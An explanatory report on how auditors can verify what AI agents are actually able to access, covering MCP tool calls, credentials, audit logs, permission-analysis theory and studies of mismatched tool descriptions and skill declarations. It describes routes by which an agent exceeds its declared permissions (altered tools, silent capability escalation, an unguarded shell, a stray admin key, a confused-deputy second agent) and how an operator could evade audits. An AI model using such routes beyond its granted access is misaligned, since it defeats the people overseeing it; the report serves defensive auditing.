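# Verifying the Declared Permissions of AI Agents: Logs, Attestation, Registries and Enforcement by Infrastructure Providers

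## What an operator claims when it says what an agent can access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier, while an agent with the right connections can open the supplier's invoice, compare it with the order and send the money. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) with five agencies from four other countries, makes much the same distinction between generative AI, which produces content for people to use, and agentic AI, which connects to software systems and can plan and act without a person stepping in.

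An agent's operator is the organisation that configures and runs it. The operator picks the model and the tools, sets the rules and hands out the credentials. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, which co-wrote that guidance, advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access. An operator that takes this advice will eventually tell a customer, an auditor or a regulator that its agent can use certain tools and data, and nothing else. Most of the difficulty is in verifying that the agent can use nothing else.

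In an invented example, a company runs an agent that pays its bills. The company declares that the agent can read one folder of invoices and pay approved suppliers up to 500 euros, and can do nothing else. Even this short declaration is ambiguous, because the 500 euro limit could apply per payment, per supplier or per day. Here it applies per payment, so the agent could send forty payments of 499 euros to one approved supplier and still comply with the declaration.

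### How a tool call reaches a resource

A language model produces only text, so other software has to act on that text. For a payment the sequence runs like this:

1. The runtime, the program that surrounds the model, shows it the task along with definitions of the available tools, here one for reading invoices and one for paying suppliers.
2. The model replies with a structured request: call the payment tool, with this payee, this amount and this invoice number.
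3. The runtime passes the request to a tool server, a program that contains the code behind the tool's name.
4. That code contacts the resource, in this case the bank's payment interface, and presents a credential.
5. The bank's answer travels back the same way, and the model takes it in before choosing the next step.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, stress that the model's choice in step 2 is only a proposal, and the surrounding system still has to decide whether anyone authorised the call. Some operators put a gateway between the runtime and the tool servers. The gateway can allow, refuse and record calls, but only those that go through it.

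The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open protocol, standardises the exchange between the runtime and tool servers. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) calls the application around the model the host. The host opens clients, each of which talks to exactly one server, enforces security policy and handles consent. Since the operator runs the host, the party that states what an agent can access also runs the main check on that access.

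Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client asks a server for its list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool expects. To use a tool, the client sends its name and the arguments. Neither the list nor the call contains the code that will run. A server can attach annotations about how a tool behaves, but the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) decided to treat all annotations as hints, which clients must distrust by default. The tool binding is the link between a tool's name and description, the code that runs and the credentials that code uses. An auditor who has only the tool list can't see the code or the credentials.

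A request uses at least two credentials, one that the client presents to the tool server and another that the tool server presents to the resource. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits a server from forwarding the client's credential to the service behind it and requires it to use a separate one. So the bank in the example receives the payment server's credential, never the agent's. If that credential covers every account the company holds, only the tool's code limits which of those accounts the agent can reach.

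A tool server that the host starts on its own machine usually takes credentials from the environment, meaning the settings and secrets available to a process when it starts. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends this for such local connections. Authorization is optional in the protocol. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) cites research by the firm Knostic that found more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet with no authentication enabled. Agents also often lack their own credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program presents to a service. A service that receives a shared key cannot distinguish the agent from other programs that hold the same key.

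### Hashes, signatures and access tokens

A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. If an auditor kept the hash of the payment tool's code from the day the company approved it, they can quickly check whether today's file is the same. A match doesn't show what the code does or whether the server is running that file.

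A digital signature ties a document to the holder of a secret key. The signer computes the signature with the secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder signed exactly this text, but not whether the text is true.

An access token is a piece of data that a program presents with its requests to show what it may do. An authorization server issues the token. The server that protects the resource then validates it and, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, also applies its own local policy. Many tokens carry scopes, which are broad labels, such as "files:read", for the permitted kinds of operation. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary scope for sending email does not specify the recipient or limit the content. A similar scope for payments would not include a 500-euro limit or a list of approved suppliers. Those restrictions would have to be set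 in the payment tool's code or in the bank's settings.

### Declared, granted, effective and exercised access

"What the agent can access" can therefore mean four different things. Each is a set of operations on resources, with any conditions on those operations. For example, a set might include "pay an approved supplier at most 500 euros".

- D, the declared permissions: the operations that the operator says the agent can perform.
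- G, the granted permissions: what the credentials and access rules issued to the agent allow on paper.
- R, the effective access: everything the agent can in fact bring about, including through flawed tools, other agents and shells (programs that run typed commands on a computer).
- X, the exercised access: the part of its effective access that the agent used in a given period.

The operator claims that R is contained in D throughout the period. In symbols, R(t) ⊆ D for every moment t in the period.

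The gap between G and R long predates AI agents. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes permission, which concerns the objects a program can access directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. G records permissions, while R concerns authority. In the paper's example, Bob lacks permission to read a password file but has the authority to read it, because Alice, who has permission, sends him copies of the text. In a mailing-list discussion, Karp (2026) notes that someone with permission to invoke a service has the authority to make whatever database update the service performs in response.

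X always lies within R, because an agent cannot have done something it was unable to do. If R changes during the period, each operation in X belonged to R when the agent performed it. Neither G nor R always contains the other. The same agent may hold a grant it cannot use, such as a token for an accounting system behind a firewall that blocks the agent, and also be able to reach something that nobody granted it. An auditor who compares G with D therefore cannot, from that comparison alone, confirm the claim if the two are identical or refute it if G is larger.

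A single exercised operation outside D refutes the claim, but a year of activity inside D is compatible with an R of any size. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes the matching point that a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a run record shows what it did. The paper's worked example, that every email with an attachment which an agent sent outside a firm in March met a stated policy, is a claim about X, whereas "nothing else" is a claim about R and is harder to verify.

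### What the invoice agent can really do

The invoice agent has four hidden discrepancies, each of which puts something into R that is missing from D.

| Discrepancy | What a list of grants shows | What the agent can bring about |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator's storage key sits in the agent's environment; the agent has never used it | The key, if whoever made the list looked there | Read, change or delete any file in the company's storage |
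| The runtime has a built-in shell that does not pass through the gateway | Nothing, unless the list covers the agent's operating-system account | Run any command that this account allows |
| The payment tool changed after approval and now accepts new payees | The same grant as before the change | Pay someone who is not an approved supplier |
| The agent can instruct a second agent that has wider rights | A right to send messages to the second agent | Whatever the second agent will do on request |

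The storage key belongs to both G and R because the agent holds it and the storage service will accept it, whoever the key was meant for. It is not in X, so even a complete record of the agent's past behaviour would not show it.

A shell gives the invoice agent broad access, because the commands it starts there inherit the rights of its account. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the problem with the ordinary Unix copy command. The user types two file names, and the command has to find and open those files itself, so it runs with the user's entire access to the file system just to copy one file. One of the agent's commands could print out the environment, including the storage key.

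The payment tool's code changed, but the agent's permission to use it did not. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) includes this among twelve attacks on agents, describing it as replacing a tool's implementation while keeping its name and version number. In another, which Zhou calls silent capability escalation, an agent certified to generate code and run tests adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials stay valid. Either change can happen without the operator's involvement. Errico and colleagues describe suppliers who publish a harmless tool server and alter it after users have adopted it.

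The second agent creates what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who cannot open the human-resources database and asks an agent with access to show all employee salaries. If the agent complies, the user gets the salaries even though the database's access rules have not changed. In the invoice case, the requester is also an agent.

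### Why "only" is a claim about absence, and why the period matters

One successful read shows that the agent can open the invoice folder. An operator that says "only" also claims that the agent cannot perform any operation outside D. Those operations are open-ended and include any on payroll files, other bank accounts, the mail system, and systems the auditor has never heard of. A single counterexample disproves the claim. Ten thousand logged payments to approved suppliers do not establish it, because removing the storage key would leave every entry unchanged.

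An auditor can still argue that an agent lacks certain access. Miller and Shapiro accept that nobody can predict in general whether Bob will end up with access to the file, but a cautious estimate can still give a reliable "no" or "maybe". To apply this to an agent, the auditor follows every permitted connection outward and assumes that each program along the way passes on everything it can. If this overestimate lies within D, so does R. If it extends beyond D, the answer is "maybe", and the auditor can narrow the estimate by accounting for how the intermediate programs behave.

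This method is hard to apply to the invoice agent. The inflated set contains all of the second agent's rights, and shrinking it would require showing that the second agent refuses requests outside its job. One could try to show this from the code of a conventional program, but nobody can determine an agent's exact sequence of tool calls beforehand, as Errico and colleagues note. The method also needs a complete map of connections, and a map that the operator drew from its own declaration would omit the shell and the key.

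All of that describes R at a single moment, but R changes. An MCP server's list of tools may change over time. When a server refuses a client for lack of scope, the client can request a new token with more scopes, which the Model Context Protocol calls a step-up flow. If no person has to approve the request, the agent effectively had the wider access all along, and a careful auditor would count it in R from the start. Surapani and colleagues describe tool-set drift, in which an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments without anyone deploying new code.

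Inspections on the first and last days of March therefore don't cover the days between them. Someone could remove the storage key on the morning of an inspection and put it back that evening. To extend a finding from a moment to a period, the auditor needs either a record of every change to the agent's tools, credentials and connections, or a barrier that made unrecorded changes impossible. D must also stay fixed, because otherwise the operator could respond to each discovery by amending it. Zhao's conditions for an auditable claim include naming the policy version and the period it covers before anyone reaches a verdict.

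### Mistaken, careless and deceptive operators

Very different operators could produce the same four discrepancies. An honest operator might have reviewed the payment tool properly, but kept repeating a statement that became false when the tool's supplier changed the code a month later. This operator will hand over whatever evidence it has, and an auditor who compares the approved code with the current code will probably find the error.

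A careless operator has never checked what its agent can access. It hasn't listed the secrets in the agent's environment or found out whether the runtime includes a shell, so its declaration describes only the intended design. The records it hands over are genuine but incomplete. Errico and colleagues think this is an easy mistake to make, because MCP lets people without security training connect an agent to a data warehouse, an email account and a customer-support system without realising how much access they have granted.

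A deceptive operator knows about the key and the shell. It can choose which records the auditor receives, present a clean copy of the agent instead of the one in use, and time its changes around inspections. Evidence that would expose an honest mistake may be worthless here, because the operator supplies it and has a reason to falsify it.

Published threat models tend to leave out operators that mislead their auditors. Surapani and colleagues consider careless and malicious users, outside attackers, compromised sub-agents, tool providers who misdescribe their tools, and insiders who hand out overly broad credentials, but not a misleading operator. Zhou assumes an attacker who can take over agents but cannot compromise the people and organisations above them. Guarantees proved on that assumption protect an honest operator from a rogue agent, but an auditor cannot simply assume they hold when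 the operator is dishonest. The auditor also cannot tell from the records whether the operator is honest, since Zhao holds that intent cannot be determined even when every record is present. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how much dishonesty the evidence must withstand.

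## What records can and cannot prove in principle

Zhao makes that decision explicit. In the model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) can omit things from its own records but cannot tamper with anyone else's. Zhao then proves results about which verdicts an auditor can ever reach on what an agent did. With one further step, which the paper does not take, the same reasoning extends to what an agent can access, where the auditor has even less to work with.

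### What makes a claim auditable

A claim about an agent is auditable, in Zhao's definition, when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records it requires, each obtainable from a named writer
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

An auditor can tell that "Our agent is safe" does not meet the definition without opening any records. Part of the invoice declaration can meet it if the company rewrites that part as "In March, every payment the agent made was for 500 euros or less and went to a supplier on version 4 of the approved list." The bank writes the payment record, and the purchasing department keeps the list. The definition requires the writers to be named because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it afterwards. The structure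 of the definition comes from professional assurance standards.

The decision rule has three possible results. The claim is CONTRADICTED when the records establish that at least one authentic action within its scope broke the policy. It is SUPPORTED when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conformed. In every other case it is UNDECIDABLE, and the auditor names the missing record.

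Some violations consist of failing to do something required, such as getting approval for a payment. The lack of an entry in the approvals log proves that a payment was unapproved only if the log is complete for the period in question. Otherwise, someone may have approved the payment and the entry may have been lost.

### Two histories with the same records

The proofs rest on three assumptions. First, the audited party may omit actions from its records but never invents them. Second, an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter or forge those entries. Third, any approval that an independent writer records for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. Zhao defines a world as any complete history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A decision rule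 is sound if it never returns SUPPORTED for a false claim or CONTRADICTED for a true one.

In the central lemma, two worlds contain the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that reads only those records must give the same verdict in both. SUPPORTED would be wrong where the claim is false, and CONTRADICTED would be wrong where it is true, so a sound rule must return UNDECIDABLE.

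A single exception disproves the claim that every action followed the policy. Suppose the policy requires an approved grant for every action, the records show an action, and a complete, independent log of grants has none that covers it. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party does not invent records. No grant covered it, because the complete log would have included one. The records therefore prove the claim false, however many other actions conformed.

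Support is much harder to get, and three corollaries of the lemma give conditions without which it is impossible.

An auditor who has only the agent's own log cannot prove that the agent stayed within its declared permissions. If the agent violated them and the team running it left that action out of the log, the auditor would see the same records as if the violation had never happened. Adding independent records does not solve this problem if a violation could occur without changing them.

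**Authorization.** Some policies require a person to approve each action and its details, such as the payee and the amount. If the independent records do not show this approval for every action, they cannot prove that the policy was followed, because they would be the same if nobody had approved those details. For example, the click may be recorded only by the agent's own interface, or the approval record may leave out the amount.

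**Integrity versus completeness.** In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who holds an earlier hash can detect later edits. But the chain can't reveal an action that the team never logged, because all the signatures and hashes still verify without it. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over a log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

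Real audits will often violate the assumptions, but this mostly strengthens the negative results. If independent writers make mistakes or thieves use other people's accounts, more histories fit the same records, and support becomes even harder to establish. The result about exceptions depends more on the assumptions. If the team might invent entries, its own log no longer proves that an action happened, although few teams would fake a violation of their own policy.

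A bigger difficulty is that the independent writers in the paper's example are other teams in the same company. That is reasonable if the worry is one careless team. If the company itself is deceiving a regulator, its identity department is not independent, and the auditor needs records from a bank, a cloud provider or another outsider.

### The unused key

Leaving aside the shell, the altered payment tool and the second agent, suppose there are two versions of March. In one, the invoice agent holds only the credentials it needs. In the other, it also holds the administrator's storage key but never uses it. The agent opens the same invoices and makes the same payments in both, so its own log, the gateway's log, the bank's record and even the storage provider's access log are identical. These records therefore cannot prove that the agent can do nothing else, since that is true only in the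 first version.

By the same-records lemma, a sound rule that reads only records of actions must return UNDECIDABLE. Zhao states the lemma for claims about actions. To extend it to permissions, a world must include what the agent could have done as well as what it did, but the rest of the proof is unchanged.

An auditor checking claims about actions can fill gaps in coverage by getting an independent record of every action. The log here was already complete, accurate and independent, but it could not reveal the key because holding a key is not an action.

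To tell the two versions apart, the auditor also needs a complete inventory of grants, listing every credential the agent holds or can obtain and everything each one gives access to. No single party is well placed to compile it. The storage provider can list all the keys it has issued, but it will list this one under the administrator's name and cannot know that a copy is in the agent's environment. Someone who searches the environment can find the copy, but the operator controls the environment. An incomplete inventory has the same weakness as an incomplete log, since an inventory that omits the key looks the same as that of an agent without the key.

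The operator's claim is still easy to disprove, even with an incomplete inventory. If the auditor finds the key and the storage provider accepts it from the agent's machine, the claim is false.

### Why today's grants may not settle future access

Even a complete inventory describes one moment, and grants change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no general method can calculate, from today's grants and the rules for changing them, whether an agent could ever obtain access to storage.

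They modelled permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a user or a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. A command may first test whether certain rights are present. It then carries out a short series of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

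A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell of the access matrix that did not already contain it. Leaks are not necessarily bad, since ordinary file sharing is a leak in this sense. The analyst therefore removes the trusted subjects, who could give the right away but will not, and asks whether the remaining subjects can cause a leak.

The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a subject. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself, and ownership rights link the subjects in order. Another right marks the machine's current state and position. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that stands for the final state then appears in the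 table exactly when the machine reaches that state. A method that could predict every leak could therefore tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors elsewhere in the original paper, but the undecidability result stands. They also proved that it is undecidable whether a particular subject can obtain a particular right to a particular object, which is the question an auditor would ask.

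This result matters less in practice than it may seem, because analysts can still settle individual systems and restricted classes of systems, as Harrison and colleagues stressed. For example, an algorithm exists if each command performs only one step, although such a system could not create a file and record its owner in the same command. If no command can create anything, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so every known general method may take exponentially long. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take the 1976 paper to mean that the calculation is never possible. They say the paper shows that it is "depressingly easy" to design rules that make the calculation impossible.

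### A permission system that an auditor can analyse

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, gave a fast method for one restricted system, the take-grant model. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a response to the undecidability result. The model draws subjects and objects as points and rights as arrows between them, and only four rules can change the picture:

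- Take: a subject with the "take" right over another point can copy any right held there.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over another point can give it any right that the subject itself holds.
- Create: a subject can make a new point and hold any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up its own rights over a point.

In the take-grant model, whether one point in the graph can acquire a right to another depends on whether certain kinds of path connect them. A program can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph. According to Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, this holds even when subjects can create any number of new objects.

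If two subjects cooperate, rights can flow backwards along a take or grant arrow as well as forwards. Any subject in a cluster connected by such arrows can therefore obtain every right that any other subject in the cluster holds. Snyder also worked out when a subject can steal a right, which means obtaining it without any original holder granting it. He also determined the smallest number of subjects that must act for a transfer to succeed. An auditor could use that number to rank risks, because a route that the invoice agent can complete alone is more urgent than one that requires four programs to collude.

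If the second agent could hand its credentials to the invoice agent, the auditor would have to count all of them as the invoice agent's. But here the invoice agent has only the right to send messages. No credential moves, so under the take-grant test it cannot acquire the second agent's rights, even though the second agent may still do what the invoice agent asks.

### Access through other programs

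*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) distinguishes de jure acquisition of information, in which a user holds the right to read it and uses that right, from de facto acquisition, in which the user gets it without that right. In the paper's example, Baker has no right to read Charlie's file but reads a copy that Charlie leaves in a shared mailbox. A third user, Abel, who has the take right over Baker, can then take Baker's right to read the mailbox and see the file too, even if Charlie meant it only for Baker. A program can check for these flows in time proportional to the size of the graph of users, files and rights, assuming that everyone who could pass information on does so.

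Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction between permission and authority from this work. They argue that formal analysts relied for decades only on the cautious estimate, which treats every program as hostile, and so wrongly dismissed some workable policies as impossible. For the invoice agent, the cautious estimate includes every account that the payment server's credential covers. An auditor who reads the payment tool's code and confirms that the server is running it can justify a much smaller estimate.

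That approach works poorly for the second agent, because a language model chooses its actions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict whether an agent coupled to a general computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting context and running time makes the problem decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete. The paper also shows that agents which are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely together, so an auditor cannot show that the pair is safe by examining each agent separately.

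Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case of access through another program. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output destroyed the billing information.

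The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which it was using. Hardy notes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and "became wrong" when the company added the licence. A new grant to one program can let another party do more through that program, even if that party's own grants stay the same. An auditor therefore needs a record of changes to the second agent's permissions as well as the invoice agent's.

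Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces the problem to ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. An agent exercises ambient authority when its runtime attaches the same powerful credential to every request. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

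A system can legitimately act for a requester with fewer rights. The payment server acts for such a requester whenever it uses its bank credential for the invoice agent. Under the test in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), the action is legitimate if the requester was entitled to cause the result, even if it could not have produced the result directly. A payment of 300 euros to an approved supplier passes that test, but reading the payroll files through the second agent fails it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) finds that no widely deployed authorization system completely solves the problem of limiting authority as agents delegate to one another.

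The same-records lemma also applies here, and the result is worse than for the storage key. Suppose the second agent refuses requests outside the declaration in one world and complies with them in another, but the invoice agent never makes such a request. The action logs and both agents' inventories of grants are identical in the two worlds. Telling the worlds apart requires evidence about how the second agent would respond, unless a barrier makes its response irrelevant.

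### Designing for analysis, and settling for less than proof

An operator that wants its claims to be checkable should keep its permission system simple enough to analyse. The simplest way to deal with the second agent is to remove the invoice agent's connection to it. In the capability systems Miller and colleagues describe, passing on a right can connect two objects only if a path already exists between them. If the invoice agent has no path to the second agent, an auditor can ignore the second agent's rights.

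If agents have to delegate, the rules can at least prevent rights from growing as they are passed on. Bishop reports that the safety question is decidable for systems in which a child never has more rights than its parent and the types of subject that create one another never form a loop. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies a similar restriction to agents. Each delegated grant must stay within its parent grant's purpose, data labels, operations and permitted destinations, and must allow fewer further delegations. In its example, an agent that may send results only to the user or to internal systems cannot give a helper the right to send them to an outside web address. The restriction would not constrain a second agent that already holds wider rights of its own, unless that agent had to handle each request under the requester's grant.

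A design can also be too simple to enforce a rule about sequences of actions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers two actions that are each allowed alone but forbidden in sequence. For example, an agent may add a supplier or pay one, but may not pay a supplier it has just added. A control that looks only at the current action and a fixed list of allowed actions receives the same input whether or not the agent has just added the supplier, so it must either permit the forbidden sequence or block harmless payments. To avoid both, it needs some memory of earlier actions.

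A sound design also does not guarantee a secure system. Bishop calls an abstract model safe if it cannot reach a state in which a forbidden transfer occurs, and a real system secure only if it also implements that model correctly. The invoice agent's shell is missing from the operator's model, and its payment tool no longer matches the version the company approved, so no calculation on the approved model would find either problem.

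Auditors look for reasonable assurance, not mathematical proof, so they sample, tolerate small errors and accept some risk of being wrong. Zhao says that the paper's verdicts are not assurance opinions and leaves sampling and materiality aside. Reasonable assurance is a lower standard than proof, but it still requires evidence that bears on the question. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has the storage key, and that an agent with the key would use it in one year out of ten. A full year of logs showing no use of the key would lower that chance to about 47%.

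Searching for keys is far more informative. If one in twenty of a large company's agents held a stray key, an auditor who searched 60 agents chosen at random would have less than a 5% chance of finding none. A clean result would be good evidence that fewer than one in twenty agents hold a stray key, provided the search reliably finds them. A deceptive operator could remove the keys before the auditor arrived, so the auditor would have to choose the agents and search them without notice.

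## Comparing declarations with code and configuration

An auditor can start searching for stray keys before the agent runs, because many keys are stored in files. The auditor can also read the tool manifest, which lists the tools the agent may call, the configuration files, which hold the runtime's settings and connections, and the source code, which determines what each tool does. Access rules at a bank or cloud provider need a separate analysis, and the operator's files rarely contain all of them.

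An auditor can determine what a configuration permits by reading its files. In Zhao's worked case, a firm's manifest does not limit where its document agent can send email, although the agent's task involves one outside lawyer. From this alone, the auditor can conclude that the agent may email any domain. A configuration is therefore better evidence than a log for a claim that an agent may do "nothing else", provided the configuration is complete and belongs to the agent that actually runs.

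### Reading the configuration

Software can do some of the work of reading code and configuration. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that parses nine MCP configuration file formats. Its rules flag overly broad file access, sensitive environment variables, missing authentication and missing sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can access). Others flag risky deployment settings, such as one that lets a program run administrator commands without a password. The rule on environment variables might catch the invoice agent's storage key if the key appears in a file that the scanner parses.

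Settings also interact, so the auditor has to know the order in which the runtime applies them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies a permission mode before it checks the list of allowed tools. According to Anthropic, bypassPermissions mode approves every call that reaches this step, except for certain actions that no mode approves automatically. An auditor who read only a short list of allowed tools would therefore underestimate what the agent can do in this mode.

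The limits may also be spread over several places. Anthropic lists permission rules, hooks (commands that run at set points in a session) and the tool lists of subagents (helpers that the main agent starts). A subagent's tool list restricts it, but Anthropic notes that a subagent with memory enabled also gets tools to read, write and edit files.

### Tool descriptions and the code behind them

Under MCP an agent picks its tools by their descriptions, and the protocol has no built-in check of those descriptions against the code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often the two disagree. They write Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, such as changed files or data sent elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if

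Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊈ Ψ(claimed).

In words, the tool either functions differently from its description or has an effect that the description leaves out. Shi and colleagues divide these mismatches into seven types. The last column below adds what each type would mean for an auditor checking a claim of "nothing else".

| Type | Example | Access beyond the description? |
|---|---|---|
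| Undeclared function | "Search local files" also searches cloud storage | Yes |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files" searches only local ones | No, unless the missing part is a safeguard |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files" deletes a file | Yes |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Impossible to judge |
| Heavy resource use | A file search first indexes the whole disk | Often |
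| Changed state | A file search opens the folder's permissions to everyone | Yes |
| Data leak | A file search uploads the query to a remote server | Yes |

The DCIChecker program works in two stages. It first finds each tool in the source code and bundles the tool's code with the project functions it calls, up to three levels deep. The bundle also lists sensitive operations such as network requests and reads of environment variables. A language model then compares the bundle with the tool's description.

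The wording of the question strongly affected the results. On 400 real tools that the researchers labelled by hand, asking the model whether description and code were consistent caught only 47% of the inconsistent ones. Asking whether they were inconsistent caught all of them, but about a fifth of the alarms were false. DCIChecker therefore uses both prompts. If both answers give the same label, it accepts that label. Otherwise, as happened for 153 of the 400 tools, it uses a third prompt to have the model weigh the two sets of reasons. The combined method reached 96% precision (the share of alarms that were right) and 97% recall (the share of inconsistencies it caught).

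That recall figure is too high for everyday use because the sample overrepresented flagged tools. It contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had passed and 200 that it had flagged, whereas in the full collection DCIChecker passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools (2.5%) should have been flagged. Applied to the roughly 15,100 tools it passed overall, that rate implies about 380 missed inconsistencies and a recall nearer 83%. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but an auditor should not expect 97% recall in practice.

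In the full measurement, DCIChecker extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python and found 1,907 (9.93%) inconsistent. Excluding the 2,170 tools with no description, the share was 11.2% of 17,030. Of the servers, 35% had at least one inconsistent tool, and 8% accounted for 60% of the cases.

Not all of these mismatches would matter in a permissions audit. The most common type, at 35.4% of cases, was overclaiming, where a tool does less than its description says, and this usually adds nothing to R. Excluding overclaims, about 7% of the comparable tools still have a mismatch. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of all cases.

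Some overclaims matter because the code lacks a limit that the description promises. Shi and colleagues found a trading tool whose description said a user would approve each order, while the code submitted orders directly. Another was described as running queries "safely" on a salaries database, but it executed any command it received. If the invoice company had copied its declaration from descriptions like these, the declaration would have been false from the first day.

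Ordinary code scanners are a poor substitute for DCIChecker. Of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-labelled set, Bandit flagged 34 and Semgrep flagged 5, although the comparison favours DCIChecker because the set came from its own output. According to *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), part of the difficulty is that scanners find a program's entry points by recognising the patterns of common web frameworks, while MCP servers register their tools in many other ways.

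A scanner can also miss vulnerabilities because of the programming language a server is written in. In a test of nine deliberately vulnerable servers, *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports that static analysis missed all seven written in JavaScript, while a sandbox run identified every one. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes a better method for extracting tools from code, which recovered every tool in a sample of JavaScript and TypeScript projects and 94% of those in Python projects. An auditor who receives an empty scan report should first check whether the scanner could parse the code.

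### What agent skills declare

Agent skills are less strictly defined than MCP tools, which have a fixed interface. Anthropic describes a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, which the agent loads when relevant, and often some scripts. The skill runs within the agent's session, with whatever files, network access and credentials the agent already has. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the agent runs one of the scripts, only the output reaches the model. Because the model doesn't have to see the code, someone else should review it.

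*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, 3,947 from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub. A language model read every file in each bundle and inferred what the skill could do. It found evidence that half the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could reach credentials. Most of the skills were harmless in intent, since only 5.4% received a suspicious or malicious verdict.

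Authors can list tools in a field called allowed-tools, in the header of SKILL.md. Few do. Of the 6,061 skills whose header the researchers could parse, 770 listed anything, or 12.7%. For those 770 they compared the list with the capabilities they had inferred from the files:

| Result | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| List matches the bundle | 166 | 22% |
| List only understates it | 300 | 39% |
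| List only overstates it | 147 | 19% |
| List does both, for different capabilities | 157 | 20% |

Altogether, 59% of the declarations understated the bundle's capabilities in at least one respect. They most often omitted shell commands and network access, and they tended to list file reading that the skill did not need. The comparison left out credentials and environment variables because the declaration field has no terms for them, so a skill that could read the storage key would have no way to declare it there.

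ClawHub authors used the field more often than skillsmp authors did (in 17.7% of skills against 9.9%), but their lists also understated the bundle more often (88% against 31%). The study does not establish why. ClawHub's skills carried more risk in general, so their authors may have had more to leave out.

### A list that grants and does not restrict

The specification defines allowed-tools as a list of tools that the skill's author pre-approves. In Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user for confirmation, and every other tool stays available as before. The list therefore doesn't limit which tools the skill can use. A skill that leaves the shell off the list can still use the shell, though the user may see a prompt first.

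An author who wants the user to confirm each shell command has a good reason to leave the shell off the list, and Pandey and colleagues would count that list as understated. The 59% figure is strong evidence that an auditor cannot use these lists as a statement of access, but much weaker evidence that authors are careless or dishonest. Overstated lists affect safety more directly, because each surplus entry removes a confirmation prompt.

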